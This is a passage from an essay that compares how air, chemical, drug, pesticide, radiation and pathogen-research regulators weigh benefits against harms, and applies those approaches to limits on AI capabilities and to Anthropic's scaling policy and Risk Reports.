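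| Patients at a hospital that can't patch | Yes | Hardly at all | No |

The patients have the strongest objection. Replacing the hospital's old equipment would help answer it, because the patients would share in the protection, but more revenue for the developer or better patches at the bank would not. A regulator who accepts Hansson's condition could make release depend on such help, and OpenAI's subsidised access for water suppliers and local governments is a modest step towards that.

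The condition does not specify how large the "system" is. If a regulator examines each capability separately, nearly every dangerous one will fail because it leaves somebody worse off. If the system is modern technology as a whole, nearly every capability will pass, since even patients at the worst-protected hospital benefit from electricity and antibiotics. Examining each capability separately makes more sense for a capability limit, because the patients will have those benefits whether or not the developer releases the model.

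Trading risks for benefits is closer to fair with pandemics, because everyone is at risk from an engineered virus and everyone may one day need a vaccine that AI helped to design. But this holds only if the vaccine reaches poor countries as well as rich ones.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Many people think that killing is worse than letting die, so they might count a death from misuse more heavily than a life saved. A developer who releases a model that terrorists use to make a virus has helped to cause deaths, whereas one who withholds a model that would have sped up a vaccine has failed to prevent deaths.

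Norcross doubts that the distinction between killing and letting die matters much, but he grants for the sake of argument that it does and asks how much. He rejects the view that killing one person is worse than letting others die, however many they are, and gives the example of a bomb that will destroy all life on Earth if it detects anyone inside Disneyland at noon. With ten seconds left, a sharpshooter sees an absent-minded man inside the park. If she shoots him, she kills intentionally. If she doesn't, she kills no one but lets everyone die, including him. Norcross thinks it can't be worse to shoot. He concludes that killing is at most some number of times worse than letting die, perhaps ten or a hundred.

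The relative weight of deaths caused and deaths not prevented can still decide a case. Suppose, as in the earlier pandemic example, that a capability prevents two natural pandemics for every disaster it causes, and that each pandemic or disaster kills 10 million people. If a death the developer causes counts more than twice as much as one it fails to prevent, the developer should withhold the capability.

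But a developer whose model helps a terrorist hasn't killed anyone in the way the sharpshooter has. The terrorist decides to kill, and the developer doesn't want the result. This puts most of the blame on the terrorist and is a reason to give the developer's contribution less weight than a killing. The developer still bears some responsibility, especially if the misuse was easy to foresee and prevent. Someone who sells kitchen knives bears little responsibility for a stabbing, but someone who hands out explosives at a bus station shares the blame with whoever sets them off. A developer who vets and monitors its users is more like the knife seller.

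A terrorist's guilt is no reason for a regulator to ignore the victims. Governments try to prevent murders even though the murderers are to blame for them.

A regulator who forbids a model's release also differs from a developer who withholds it, because the regulator stops someone else from helping people. The developer usually just fails to help people it had no duty to help. Most people would consider it much worse to hold back a lifeguard than to fail to save a drowning swimmer, and forbidding the release is more like holding back the lifeguard. If a limit delays a vaccine, the regulator can't dismiss the resulting deaths as something it merely allowed. The distinction between causing and allowing deaths therefore gives a regulator little reason to count misuse deaths more heavily than the deaths a limit would cause.

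### Lives and money

The lawyer Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman object to converting lives into dollars at all. In *Pricing the Priceless* (2002), they call cost-benefit analysis of environmental rules a "deeply flawed method" that repeatedly gives misleading results. They argue that life and health aren't goods with a price. In their view, the extra pay a worker accepts for a slightly more dangerous job doesn't measure what his death would mean, and nobody can buy the right to kill him for that amount. They also object that a total in dollars leaves out who gains, who suffers and whether the result is fair.

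The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who defends cost-benefit analysis, replies that the official figure describes small risks and was never meant as the price of a life. If someone would pay $142 to avoid such a risk, a rule that protects her from it but charges her $500 makes her worse off by her own judgement. Sunstein considers cases easy when the people a rule protects also pay for it. Capability limits are usually harder, because patients at a badly protected hospital, for example, may bear most of the risk while software companies and their customers get most of the economic gain. The amount those patients would pay to reduce their own risk doesn't determine how much risk others should be allowed to impose on them for profit.

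Defenders of cost-benefit analysis also point out that a regulator can't avoid the trade by refusing to name a price. Suppose that a limit on exploits costs the economy $5.8 billion a year, one of the guesses in the earlier calculation, and prevents 100 deaths. The limit then costs $58 million per death prevented, and a regulator who imposes or rejects it is deciding whether that cost is acceptable. This is true, but it doesn't show that a correct price exists or that officials should have started from one.

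Heinzerling and Ackerman's argument may also be too weak to justify strict limits. Norcross considers the possibility that a death and a large number of headaches are incomparable, meaning that neither is worse and they aren't equally bad. When releasing a model and withholding it are incomparable in this way, what the regulator should do depends on the rule for choosing, but neither of two possible rules requires withholding it. If an action must be at least as good as every alternative, both options are wrong. If it is enough that no alternative is better, both are permissible.

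Doubts about converting lives into money are a better reason to report deaths and income separately. At level 4 of the earlier example, a regulator could state that unrestricted release would cause 400 deaths a year, prevent 250 and add $1.42 billion to incomes. Officials could still decide that the income justified some deaths, but they would have to say so openly instead of relying on an exchange rate.

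### Lives on both sides

When the benefit is a life saved, it can be compared with deaths without this conversion. Someone who dies because a vaccine came late has a complaint that contractualists can't dismiss as trivial. When the strongest complaints on each side are equal, Scanlon favours the side with more people. Philosophers dispute his argument for this, but Rüger, who criticises other kinds of aggregation, finds the conclusion highly plausible. A contractualist can therefore subtract lives saved from deaths while refusing to subtract income.

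At level 4, unrestricted release fails this test because it causes 400 deaths and prevents only 250. Restricted access passes, even without counting economic gains, because it causes 80 deaths and prevents 225.

Unrestricted release fails at the three lower levels too, so the example's tolerance of 100 deaths a year must be justified some other way, most obviously by economic gains. Anyone who thinks no amount of money can outweigh a death will struggle to defend a tolerance above zero for a capability that causes more deaths than it prevents.

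Hansson's objection still applies when both the benefits and the harms are counted in lives. If AI saves patients at well-run hospitals and kills a smaller number at badly run ones, the exchange is unfair to the patients at the badly run hospitals. A regulator can reduce the unfairness by helping those hospitals patch their software, but may not be able to eliminate it.

Another of Frick's cases shows that even a theory that resists adding up harms across people has to consider the total when many lives are at stake. A miner is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. For the same money, the mine's owners could cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue the trapped man, since none of the others faces anything as bad as certain death. But if there were 1,000 other miners, choosing the rescue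 would mean about 20 more deaths among them on average. Frick concedes that with numbers like these his theory at some point "goes too far" and needs help from a principle that considers the total loss of life.

Capability limits rarely involve an identifiable person like the trapped miner. Nobody can name in advance the people an engineered virus would kill or those a faster vaccine would save, so neither group has the special claim that Frick gives to an identified person. The two groups may still be treated very differently. Norcross observes that people donate generously when television shows one sick child, but may give less to an appeal for thousands of unnamed children. After an attack, the victims can be identified, and their families can demand to know why the government allowed the model's release. If a limit on AI delays a vaccine, the families of people who die before it arrives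 will probably never learn that the limit caused the delay.

AI companies argue for the benefits of their products, but they have revenue to protect, and an Ebola patient in Congo may never be their customer. A government could have a public health agency estimate how many deaths each proposed limit would cause through delay. The agency should have to meet the same standard of evidence as the people who estimate deaths from misuse, because it is easy to invent deaths among people no one can identify.

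## How other regulators treat benefits

Regulators of air pollution, chemicals, medicines and radiation differ on whether benefits can offset harm. Some consider only harm, others weigh harm against benefits, and a few set a limit on harm and weigh benefits only below that limit.

### Judging harm alone

Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must limit common air pollutants to levels "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1997 it revised the limits for ozone and airborne particles. Trucking companies and several states challenged the new limits, arguing partly that the EPA should have considered costs. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the EPA may not consider costs when setting these limits. The EPA has to find the highest concentration that public health can tolerate,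 lower it to leave a margin, and set the limit there.

The companies' best argument was that strict limits can damage health too, for example by closing an industry and impoverishing its workers. The Court called this "unquestionably true" but held that Congress had provided for it elsewhere, by letting states consider costs when they decide which polluters must cut emissions. The Court also thought costs had so much potential for "canceling the conclusions" drawn from direct health effects that Congress would have mentioned them if it wanted them counted. If a developer may count all of AI's economic gains, those gains could likewise cancel the conclusions drawn from AI's direct harms.

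The EPA must still judge how much harm to tolerate, because ozone and particles do some damage at any concentration above zero and the Clean Air Act contains no figure for how much is too much. Someone who thinks regulators should count benefits when setting a limit could reply that benefits influence this judgement whether or not the EPA admits it.

The same litigation also considered whether a pollutant's benefits should count. Ozone near the ground blocks some ultraviolet light, so it may prevent a few skin cancers and cataracts. In 1999 the appeals court ordered the EPA to take this into account, and in 2003 the EPA found the evidence too uncertain to justify a looser limit. So even this strict law allows regulators to count a pollutant's own health benefits, though not the economic cost of controlling it. Defensive benefits of AI, such as a vaccine that arrives sooner, are more like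 those health benefits than like the cost of controls.

The comparison fails in one important respect. A power station can fit filters and still sell electricity because nobody wants the ozone, but an AI's ability to find software flaws may be what its customers are paying for.

Chemicals are closer to AI, because the hazardous substance is often the product. Since 2016, the U.S. Code has required the EPA to judge, "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors", whether a chemical presents an "unreasonable risk". If it does, the EPA must restrict the chemical enough that it no longer presents that risk. The EPA considers benefits, economic effects and the availability of substitutes only when choosing among restrictions.

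A regulator who treated level 4 of the earlier example this way would reject unrestricted release because of its 400 deaths, without looking at the benefits. Either vetting users or refusing all security questions would cut the deaths to 80. The regulator would then choose vetting, because it keeps three times as much of the benefit as refusing does.

The chemicals law also lets the EPA exempt a particular use for a limited time. The EPA can do this if the use is critical and has no feasible safer alternative, if losing it might significantly disrupt the economy, national security or critical infrastructure, or if it has a "substantial benefit to health, the environment, or public safety" compared with the alternatives. The EPA has to publish its analysis. A large enough benefit can therefore keep a risky use going, but it can't change the finding of risk.

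Before 2016, the same words, "unreasonable risk", required the EPA to balance costs against danger, as EDF (2015), an environmental advocacy group, explains. Asbestos shows how much this can matter. The EPA banned most uses in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later, partly because the EPA had not shown that milder rules would be inadequate. In 2024, under the new law, the EPA banned the one type of asbestos that companies still imported. It gave chlorine makers, whose product disinfects drinking water, at least five years to change their equipment. The later ban went further partly because of the new law, but also because American industry by then used very little asbestos and had much less to lose.

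### Weighing harm against benefits

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needs "substantial evidence" that a drug works before it can approve the drug. Since 2012, the law has also required the agency to use "a structured risk-benefit assessment framework". A cancer drug that kills one patient in 100 may be worth approving if the cancer kills most patients, but a headache pill with the same risk would not be approved.

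Weighing benefits against harms works unusually well in medicine because the patient who runs the risk is the one who may get better, and a clinical trial can measure the benefits and many of the harms in the same people. AI can harm people who weren't using it for their own benefit, such as a patient who dies when an AI-assisted attack shuts down her hospital. No trial could compare her country with an otherwise identical one where the model was unavailable.

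But the FDA also considers misuse. In 2017 it asked the maker of Opana ER, an opioid painkiller, to stop selling it. The company had changed the pill to make it harder to crush and snort, and people who misused it had switched to injecting it, which contributed to an outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C. The drug still relieved pain in patients who took it as prescribed, but the FDA concluded that its benefits no longer outweighed its risks, including those to people with no prescription. Under a net test, a regulator can therefore take a useful product off the market because other people misuse it.

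The FDA can also restrict who gets a drug when this is "necessary to ensure that the benefits of the drug outweigh the risks". Thalidomide, for example, caused severe birth defects around 1960, but it also treats a bone marrow cancer. American patients can get it only through registered doctors and pharmacies, and women who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests. Restricted access to an AI works similarly, but a model's weights, unlike pills, can be copied any number of times once someone steals them.

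Pesticide law also weighs benefits against harms. The EPA may not register a pesticide that poses an unreasonable risk, "taking into account the economic, social, and environmental costs and benefits" of using it. The people who benefit are often not the people at risk. A farmer gets a bigger harvest, while the workers who pick it and the families living next to the field breathe the spray.

In 1996 Congress stopped the EPA from weighing benefits against harms when it sets limits on pesticide residues in food, with narrow exceptions. The EPA must now find a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from the residues. This gives people who eat the food a protection that farmworkers lack, although farmworkers usually face more of the chemical. A law that treats groups differently in this way may reflect who had influence in Congress as much as any principle.

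Pesticides also show how a substitute can complicate a ban. When the EPA cancelled most uses of DDT in 1972, one of the main replacements was methyl parathion, which breaks down faster in the environment but is much more poisonous to the person spraying it. The EPA delayed the ban for about six months so that farmers could learn to handle methyl parathion. Hugging Face similarly switched models when safeguards blocked its investigation, so a regulator who limits one model has to consider which model people will use instead.

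### A ceiling with weighing below it

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangers at work, divides risks into three bands in its 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It regards a risk in the top band as unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits associated with the activity". This band starts at about a 1-in-1,000 chance of death each year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Risks below about 1 in a million are "broadly acceptable", and HSE doesn't usually ask for further action on them. Koessler and colleagues report the same 1-in-10,000 and 1-in-a-million figures for the public near British nuclear plants.

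In the middle band, companies must keep reducing the risk until the next precaution would cost grossly more than the safety it buys. This test weighs each precaution against the harm it prevents, not the whole industry against all the harm it does. In the terms used for AI, HSE sets a ceiling on gross harm and, below that ceiling, compares forgone benefits with avoided harm. The ceiling isn't quite absolute, because the guide allows an activity above it to continue for "exceptional reasons".

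The word "grossly" weights the comparison towards safety. In evidence to an inquiry into a nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE suggested that for serious risks to the public, a precaution might have to cost ten times what the safety was worth before a company could refuse it. This weighting makes sense when a precaution only costs money, but it can increase total deaths when the precaution also stops something that saves lives. Restricted release at level 4 causes 80 deaths a year and prevents 225. Withholding the model would prevent the 80 deaths but allow the 225. Because 225 is less than ten times 80, a rule with a factor of ten would require withholding the model, resulting in 145 more deaths a year than restricted release. An AI regulator who borrows this test should apply the extra weighting to lost income but not to lost lives.

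HSE's ceilings also fit rare catastrophes poorly. In the earlier example of a disaster that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people, each person's yearly risk is about 1 in 8 million, well inside the "broadly acceptable" band. HSE has a separate guideline for accidents that kill 50 or more people at once, which it treats as intolerable if they are likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. The example meets that guideline too, although the Dutch nuclear rule would in effect ban a risk this large. HSE wrote its guideline for single industrial sites, where the number of people nearby limits the deaths. A regulator can copy the two-stage design for AI but will have to set new limits.

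Radiation regulators weigh benefits against harms before they apply dose limits. According to the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose 2007 recommendations most countries follow, any decision that changes people's exposure "should do more good than harm". Doses must then be as low as reasonably achievable, and no individual's dose may exceed a set limit. For the public, the limit is 1 millisievert a year from regulated sources, and for workers it is an average of 20. A hospital can't justify giving its neighbours 2 millisieverts a year by citing the benefits to its patients.

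Radiation protection requires an activity to do some good, so even a very small dose can be unacceptable. International safety standards prohibit adding radioactive material to toys and jewellery, for example, whereas HSE would hardly consider the benefits of a risk that small. An AI capability that did slight harm and no good to anyone would also fail the radiation test.

Radiation rules set no dose limit for patients. A CT scan of the abdomen can deliver about ten times the public's yearly limit, and a doctor may order it if it is likely to do that patient more good than harm. The patient who receives the dose also gets the diagnosis, and a fixed limit could deny her a scan she needs. The nearest equivalent in AI is a hospital that hires testers to attack its own network with a hacking model, accepting some risk of disruption to find its weaknesses. If criminals use the same model to attack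 another hospital, its patients, like people living near a radiation source, face a risk taken for someone else's benefit.

But it would be hard to set a separate limit for those patients. A radiation worker wears a badge that records the dose, so an inspector can check whether the worker has exceeded the limit. Nobody can measure how much one AI model has added to a particular patient's risk.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

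The closest precedent for regulating AI misuse is US policy on gain-of-function research. As with AI, the same knowledge could help both vaccine designers and terrorists, and one failure could kill people far away who had no part in the decision.

The dispute began in late 2011, when news spread that two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Anthony Fauci, who ran the US institute that funded infectious disease research, wrote in 2012 that the benefits of such experiments "outweigh the risks". In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson (2026) objects that nobody had done a risk-benefit analysis when Fauci wrote this.

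In October 2014, after safety lapses at several federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to study the risks and benefits of such experiments while an advisory board worked out what to recommend.

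The most quantitative part of Gryphon's 2016 report deals with accidents. Gryphon broke an accident into steps, much as modellers do with a cyberattack: a virus escapes containment, infects someone, spreads locally and then spreads worldwide. Gryphon estimated how modifying a virus would change the chance of a large outbreak and the number of deaths. It was much less confident about the absolute risk, because laboratories had poor records of how often people made mistakes.

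Gryphon could not do the same for deliberate misuse. It reviewed past thefts and attacks and compared how much damage different viruses might do, but it had no good way to predict how often someone would attempt a theft or attack. It made only qualitative judgements about published information that might help an attacker.

The benefits were even harder to estimate than the harms. Gryphon reviewed the scientific literature, interviewed researchers and asked whether safer methods could produce the same knowledge. Some benefits were concrete, such as altered flu strains that grow faster, which speeds up vaccine production. But learning which mutations help a bird virus spread among mammals saves lives only if surveillance teams later find those mutations, governments act on the warning and manufacturers respond. Gryphon described these benefits but didn't estimate how many lives they would save,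 so nobody could subtract them from its estimates of harm.

Wain-Hobson complains that Gryphon's study dealt mainly with risks and never weighed them against the benefits, which he calls "smoke". He is right that the study produced no net figure, but Gryphon's job was to supply the evidence for the advisory board to weigh. The faster-growing vaccine strains were also a real benefit.

In May 2016, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity found that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight: work expected to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. It thought funders should refuse some studies whose risks were "not justified by the potential benefits". It also proposed that they fund work in this subset only if there were "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods" that posed less risk.

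The White House issued guidance along these lines in January 2017, and the health department ended the pause that December when it adopted its own version. A panel would compare the risks and benefits of each project. Surveillance and vaccine development, including the faster-growing strains, were exempt from this review. Officials protected the best-documented benefits through these exemptions, so they never had to decide how much risk those benefits justified.

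Only a few projects went through the review, and critics argued that its definition was too narrow. A 2024 policy covered more pathogens and gave universities more responsibility for spotting dangerous work. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

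The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called for guidance to suspend federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a replacement policy was ready. The administration still planned to weigh benefits against risks, promising to "balance the prevention of catastrophic consequences" with readiness against biological threats and leadership in biotechnology. Officials had 120 days to write the replacement policy, but the magazine Reason (2025) reported in September that they had missed the deadline.

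### The 2026 policy

The United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July, more than ten months late. It divides research on pathogens as follows:

| Type of research | Federal funding | Where benefits count |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Banned | In a footnote to the definition |
| Research that could potentially turn into it | Allowed after review by an independent body | In a risk-benefit assessment |
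| The same, in an emergency or when critical to national security | Allowed after a faster review | Benefits must exceed risks to qualify for the faster review |

The ban covers research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or helping it resist vaccines, if the result could be "significant negative societal consequences". According to a footnote to that phrase, benefits to vaccines and treatments "should be weighed against" the negative consequences. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, likewise describes the ban as covering the greatest risks "without commensurate benefits".

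The definition is an odd place to weigh benefits. A vaccine researcher's work may fall outside it, and so escape the ban, if its benefits are large enough, but if officials read the footnote narrowly, the same work is forbidden however useful it is. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. An AI regulator who wants a limit that benefits can't raise would do better to weigh them in a separate exemption with published reasons, as the chemicals law does.

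The scientist and the university must submit a risk-benefit assessment for research that might become dangerous, and a plan to keep it from becoming dangerous. The independent body should make its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in an expedited review. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal money for life sciences research for up to five years.

The policy may also delay useful work. The American Society for Microbiology has warned that the restrictions could hinder outbreak response, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Other infectious disease specialists raise the same concern in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens* (2026). They may well be right, but a decade after Gryphon's study, no one seems to have estimated how many lives the research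 saves. The 2025 suspension also stays in force until agencies issue their instructions, due by 17 November 2026, and set up the reviews. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to establish their own review committees.

Under the White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research, federally funded scientists may still use AI to design new pathogens on a computer, unless a country or institution on a government list of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the pathogen. The White House will also convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy doesn't call for banning AI in hazardous projects. Controlling the laboratory step makes sense for scientists who apply for grants, but it doesn't address a terrorist who gets a design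 from a chatbot without seeking funding.

The precedent is also a limited guide to enforcement. The US government can stop much gain-of-function research by refusing to fund it, but according to the policy, stopping private work would require a new law. The leading AI companies raise their own money, so withholding federal funds would do less to restrain them. A panel can also read a scientist's proposal before the experiment starts, while an AI model answers millions of requests from people nobody has reviewed. Project-by-project review could work for biologists who want an exemption from a model's safeguards, but not for the general public.

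The benefits of AI may be easier to measure than those of the experiments Gryphon assessed. A regulator can count the software flaws that maintainers fix with a model's help, or time vaccine researchers with and without it. Gryphon had to assess what scientists might learn from an experiment, years before anyone used the findings.

### What decides the design

Much of the difference between these laws comes from whether the person at risk also benefits, whether anyone can measure the benefit, and whether something safer would do the same job.

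| Hazard | Do benefits count? | Does the person at risk benefit? | Can anyone measure the benefit? | What substitutes change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | Not in setting limits, apart from direct health effects | Only indirectly | Yes, mostly as avoided costs | How polluters meet the limit |
| Chemicals | Only in choosing restrictions and exemptions | Sometimes | Often | Whether a use qualifies for an exemption |
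| Medicines | Yes | Yes | Yes, in trials | How much benefit a new drug adds |
| Pesticides | Yes, but rarely for food residues | Often not | Yes, in crop yields | Whether a ban would make things worse |
| Radiation | Yes, but only below a limit for non-patients | Patients do, neighbours usually don't | For patients, usually | Whether a patient needs the dose |
| Pathogen research | Yes, even within the 2026 ban | Everyone might | Hardly at all | Under the 2017 rules, whether the work could go ahead |

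Who benefits seems to matter most. Completely different rules apply to a patient and a neighbour exposed to the same radiation. Pesticide law is the main exception, since it lets farmworkers bear risks for other people's profit. Hansson requires that a system of risks benefit the people exposed to it, which is a reason to treat this exception as a defect in pesticide law rather than a model for AI.

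Regulators don't always count a benefit they can measure. The EPA publishes dollar estimates of what its air quality limits will cost, but it is not allowed to use them to set the limits. Regulators also sometimes count benefits that are poorly measured, as the history of gain-of-function policy shows. When nobody can measure a benefit, the result depends heavily on which officials weigh it. Fauci and Wain-Hobson, for example, came to opposite conclusions about the same experiments.

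Regulators need much less information to judge whether a safer substitute exists than to estimate benefits. Under the 2017 rules, officials could reject an experiment because a safer one would answer the same question, without estimating how many lives either would save. An AI regulator could similarly refuse unrestricted release of a hacking model if defenders with vetted access could still do nearly all of the patching. The test has to allow for some loss, because vetted access is rarely as good for every defender. If the rule demanded an equally effective alternative, a developer could defeat any restriction by finding one volunteer software maintainer whom it excluded.

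## How AI developers and laws treat benefits

AI developers mostly write their own limits, and the first laws on advanced AI let them decide how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic has gone furthest in making benefits part of that decision. Lawmakers and other developers more often compare a model's harm with the harm that rival models or existing tools would cause anyway.

### Anthropic's change of test

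Until February 2026, Anthropic's promise took the form of a limit on gross harm, meaning harm counted without subtracting benefits. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy did not put a number on "acceptable".

Version 3 replaced that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains that total risk depends on what every developer does, so if one company pauses alone, developers with the weakest protections may set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to carry out the industry-wide measures on its own.

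Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the company estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards. It then makes a "risk-benefit determination", explaining whether and why the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's policy doesn't limit which benefits count, choose a unit for them or specify how far they must exceed the risks. Of the four positions, this is closest to subtracting all benefits.

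If Anthropic judges that the industry's total risk is high but defends going ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must also compare itself with competitors, analyse the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report. When the comparison with competitors plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must approve it too.

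Extra approval makes sense when a case rests on rivals' conduct, because that is an easy excuse. But large benefits are just as easy to claim, and a case that rests on them doesn't require the extra approval. If Anthropic decided that a model was quite dangerous but that faster medical research outweighed the danger, two executives could approve the report by themselves.

Anthropic also considers benefits when it chooses safeguards. In plans from October 2024 that remain on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company proposed to assess the trustworthiness of partners who need looser filters and "the beneficial nature of their use-case". It is better to count benefits here than when judging the whole company, because the benefit in question is the one that a particular filter would block.

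Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and keeps both the Risk Reports and the commitments about competitors.

### What the Risk Reports count

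Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) devotes about 74 pages to four threats and four pages to benefits. It groups the benefits into three kinds: directing AI towards especially useful work, making safety practices cheap enough for others to adopt, and informing the public and policymakers. The report counts only the benefits Anthropic adds beyond those from the rest of the industry, which is a fair baseline to use alongside its estimate of the risk Anthropic adds to that already posed by rivals' models.

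Two of the examples include numbers. Nonprofits get discounts of 70 to 75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used Anthropic's research connectors in the previous 28 days. Neither number measures a benefit in lives or income. To estimate the connectors' benefit, someone would need to know how much faster those scientists worked and what they discovered as a result.

Most of the other examples are about safety, such as methods for training models, published research on dangerous behaviour, and advice on California's AI bills. They don't fit well into the categories of defensive and economic benefit, because they come from having a company like Anthropic at the frontier rather than from any one ability of its models. These benefits may be real, but they are little help in deciding whether a limit on virology or hacking would be worth having, since a nonprofit's discount, for example, doesn't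 depend on the model's knowledge of viruses.

In a two-sentence determination, Anthropic concludes that its development and deployment "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things. Just before listing the benefits, Anthropic admits that its models may speed up other developers, who can copy their outputs, learn from leaked methods or attract investment because of Anthropic's success. It isn't sure whether this acceleration raises or lowers risk overall, or whether it does more good than harm. The conclusion is hard to accept as the result of a calculation, because one of the largest effects to be counted could be either a benefit or a harm.

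Anthropic's defence is that a low risk needs only a modest benefit to justify it, and that it may discuss benefits in more detail if risks rise. Six months later, it had raised three of its four risk ratings. The August ratings in this table come from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026):

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or sabotaging models | Very low but not negligible | Low |
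| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Cost-benefit test | Passed | Passed |

The second pass may well be right, since benefits could have grown as fast as risks, or could have outweighed them by a wide margin to begin with. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell which, because the company didn't state the margin for either verdict. It acknowledged in August that the balance could shift as its models become more capable.

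Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no plans to release it but isn't slowing development broadly. The public gets no direct benefit from a model it can't use but still bears some of the risk. The justification for such a model depends almost entirely on how Anthropic uses it internally, which is what outsiders can see least.

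The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists the benefits Anthropic claimed this time, including its handling of Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, its refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses, its support for some safety laws, its safeguards, and its research on the character and welfare of its models. He grants that several of these have merit but calls them "far short of what we would have hoped" from the company. Anthropic concluded that it passes its own test, which he says is what the company would be expected to think.

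### Numbers on one side only

Anthropic did put some numbers on harm. According to thezvi's account, its August estimate for new biological weapons multiplies three chances for each well-resourced group that might try to make one:

| Step | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|
| The group attempts it | 1% to 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% to 10% |
| Someone then uses the weapon or it escapes, per decade | 5% to 20% |

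Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group per decade. Anthropic's totals range from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which would be consistent with about ten such groups.

Anthropic also notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. It thinks a new weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. If "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the expected damage from new weapons would be between $1 billion and $400 billion a year. AI accounts for only part of that, and if its share were a tenth, it would add between $100 million and $40 billion a year.

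The range is too wide to settle much, and thezvi thinks even the top is too low. He points out that several of the steps have already happened in some form, and that a weapon could be released by accident. Still, critics can dispute the 5% or ask why there should be ten groups. They can't challenge the benefits in the same way, because there is no estimate of their value in any unit.

Outside reviewers have also focused on risks so far. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a small survey about how people used the model. METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by October METR was still questioning Anthropic's methods but agreed that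 the risk was low. A survey that cannot reliably show how much AI speeds up research would also be poor evidence of how much good the speed-up does.

### The argument from rivals' conduct

Anthropic describes remaining at the frontier as its main benefit. If it left, it could no longer develop safety methods on the best models or speak about them with authority, and its customers would buy from another company. This argument is as much about harm as benefit, because a safer company may prevent harm by taking customers from a more dangerous one.

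In an invented example, a developer's model causes 50 expected deaths a year. If the developer withdraws it, three quarters of the users, honest and malicious alike, move to a rival whose safeguards let through twice as much misuse. The rival's model then causes 75 more deaths, so staying in the market saves 25 lives. But if competition from the first developer also pushes four rivals into hasty releases that cause ten deaths each, staying leads to 90 deaths and leaving to 75. Which choice is safer therefore depends on how much the developer's presence accelerates its rivals, an effect Anthropic calls inherently difficult to quantify.

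Every developer can also make this argument about the others. Each probably believes its own safeguards are better than average, but they cannot all be right.

Anthropic has tried to limit the argument with two promises. If it has a clear lead with a model that can largely automate AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic can't. The first promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

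That condition may rarely hold. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in November 2026 that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic nevertheless postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. This is some evidence that a company can pause briefly without losing its place, which weakens the claim that any unilateral delay would let worse developers take the lead. It doesn't show that a company could keep its place after pausing for a year.

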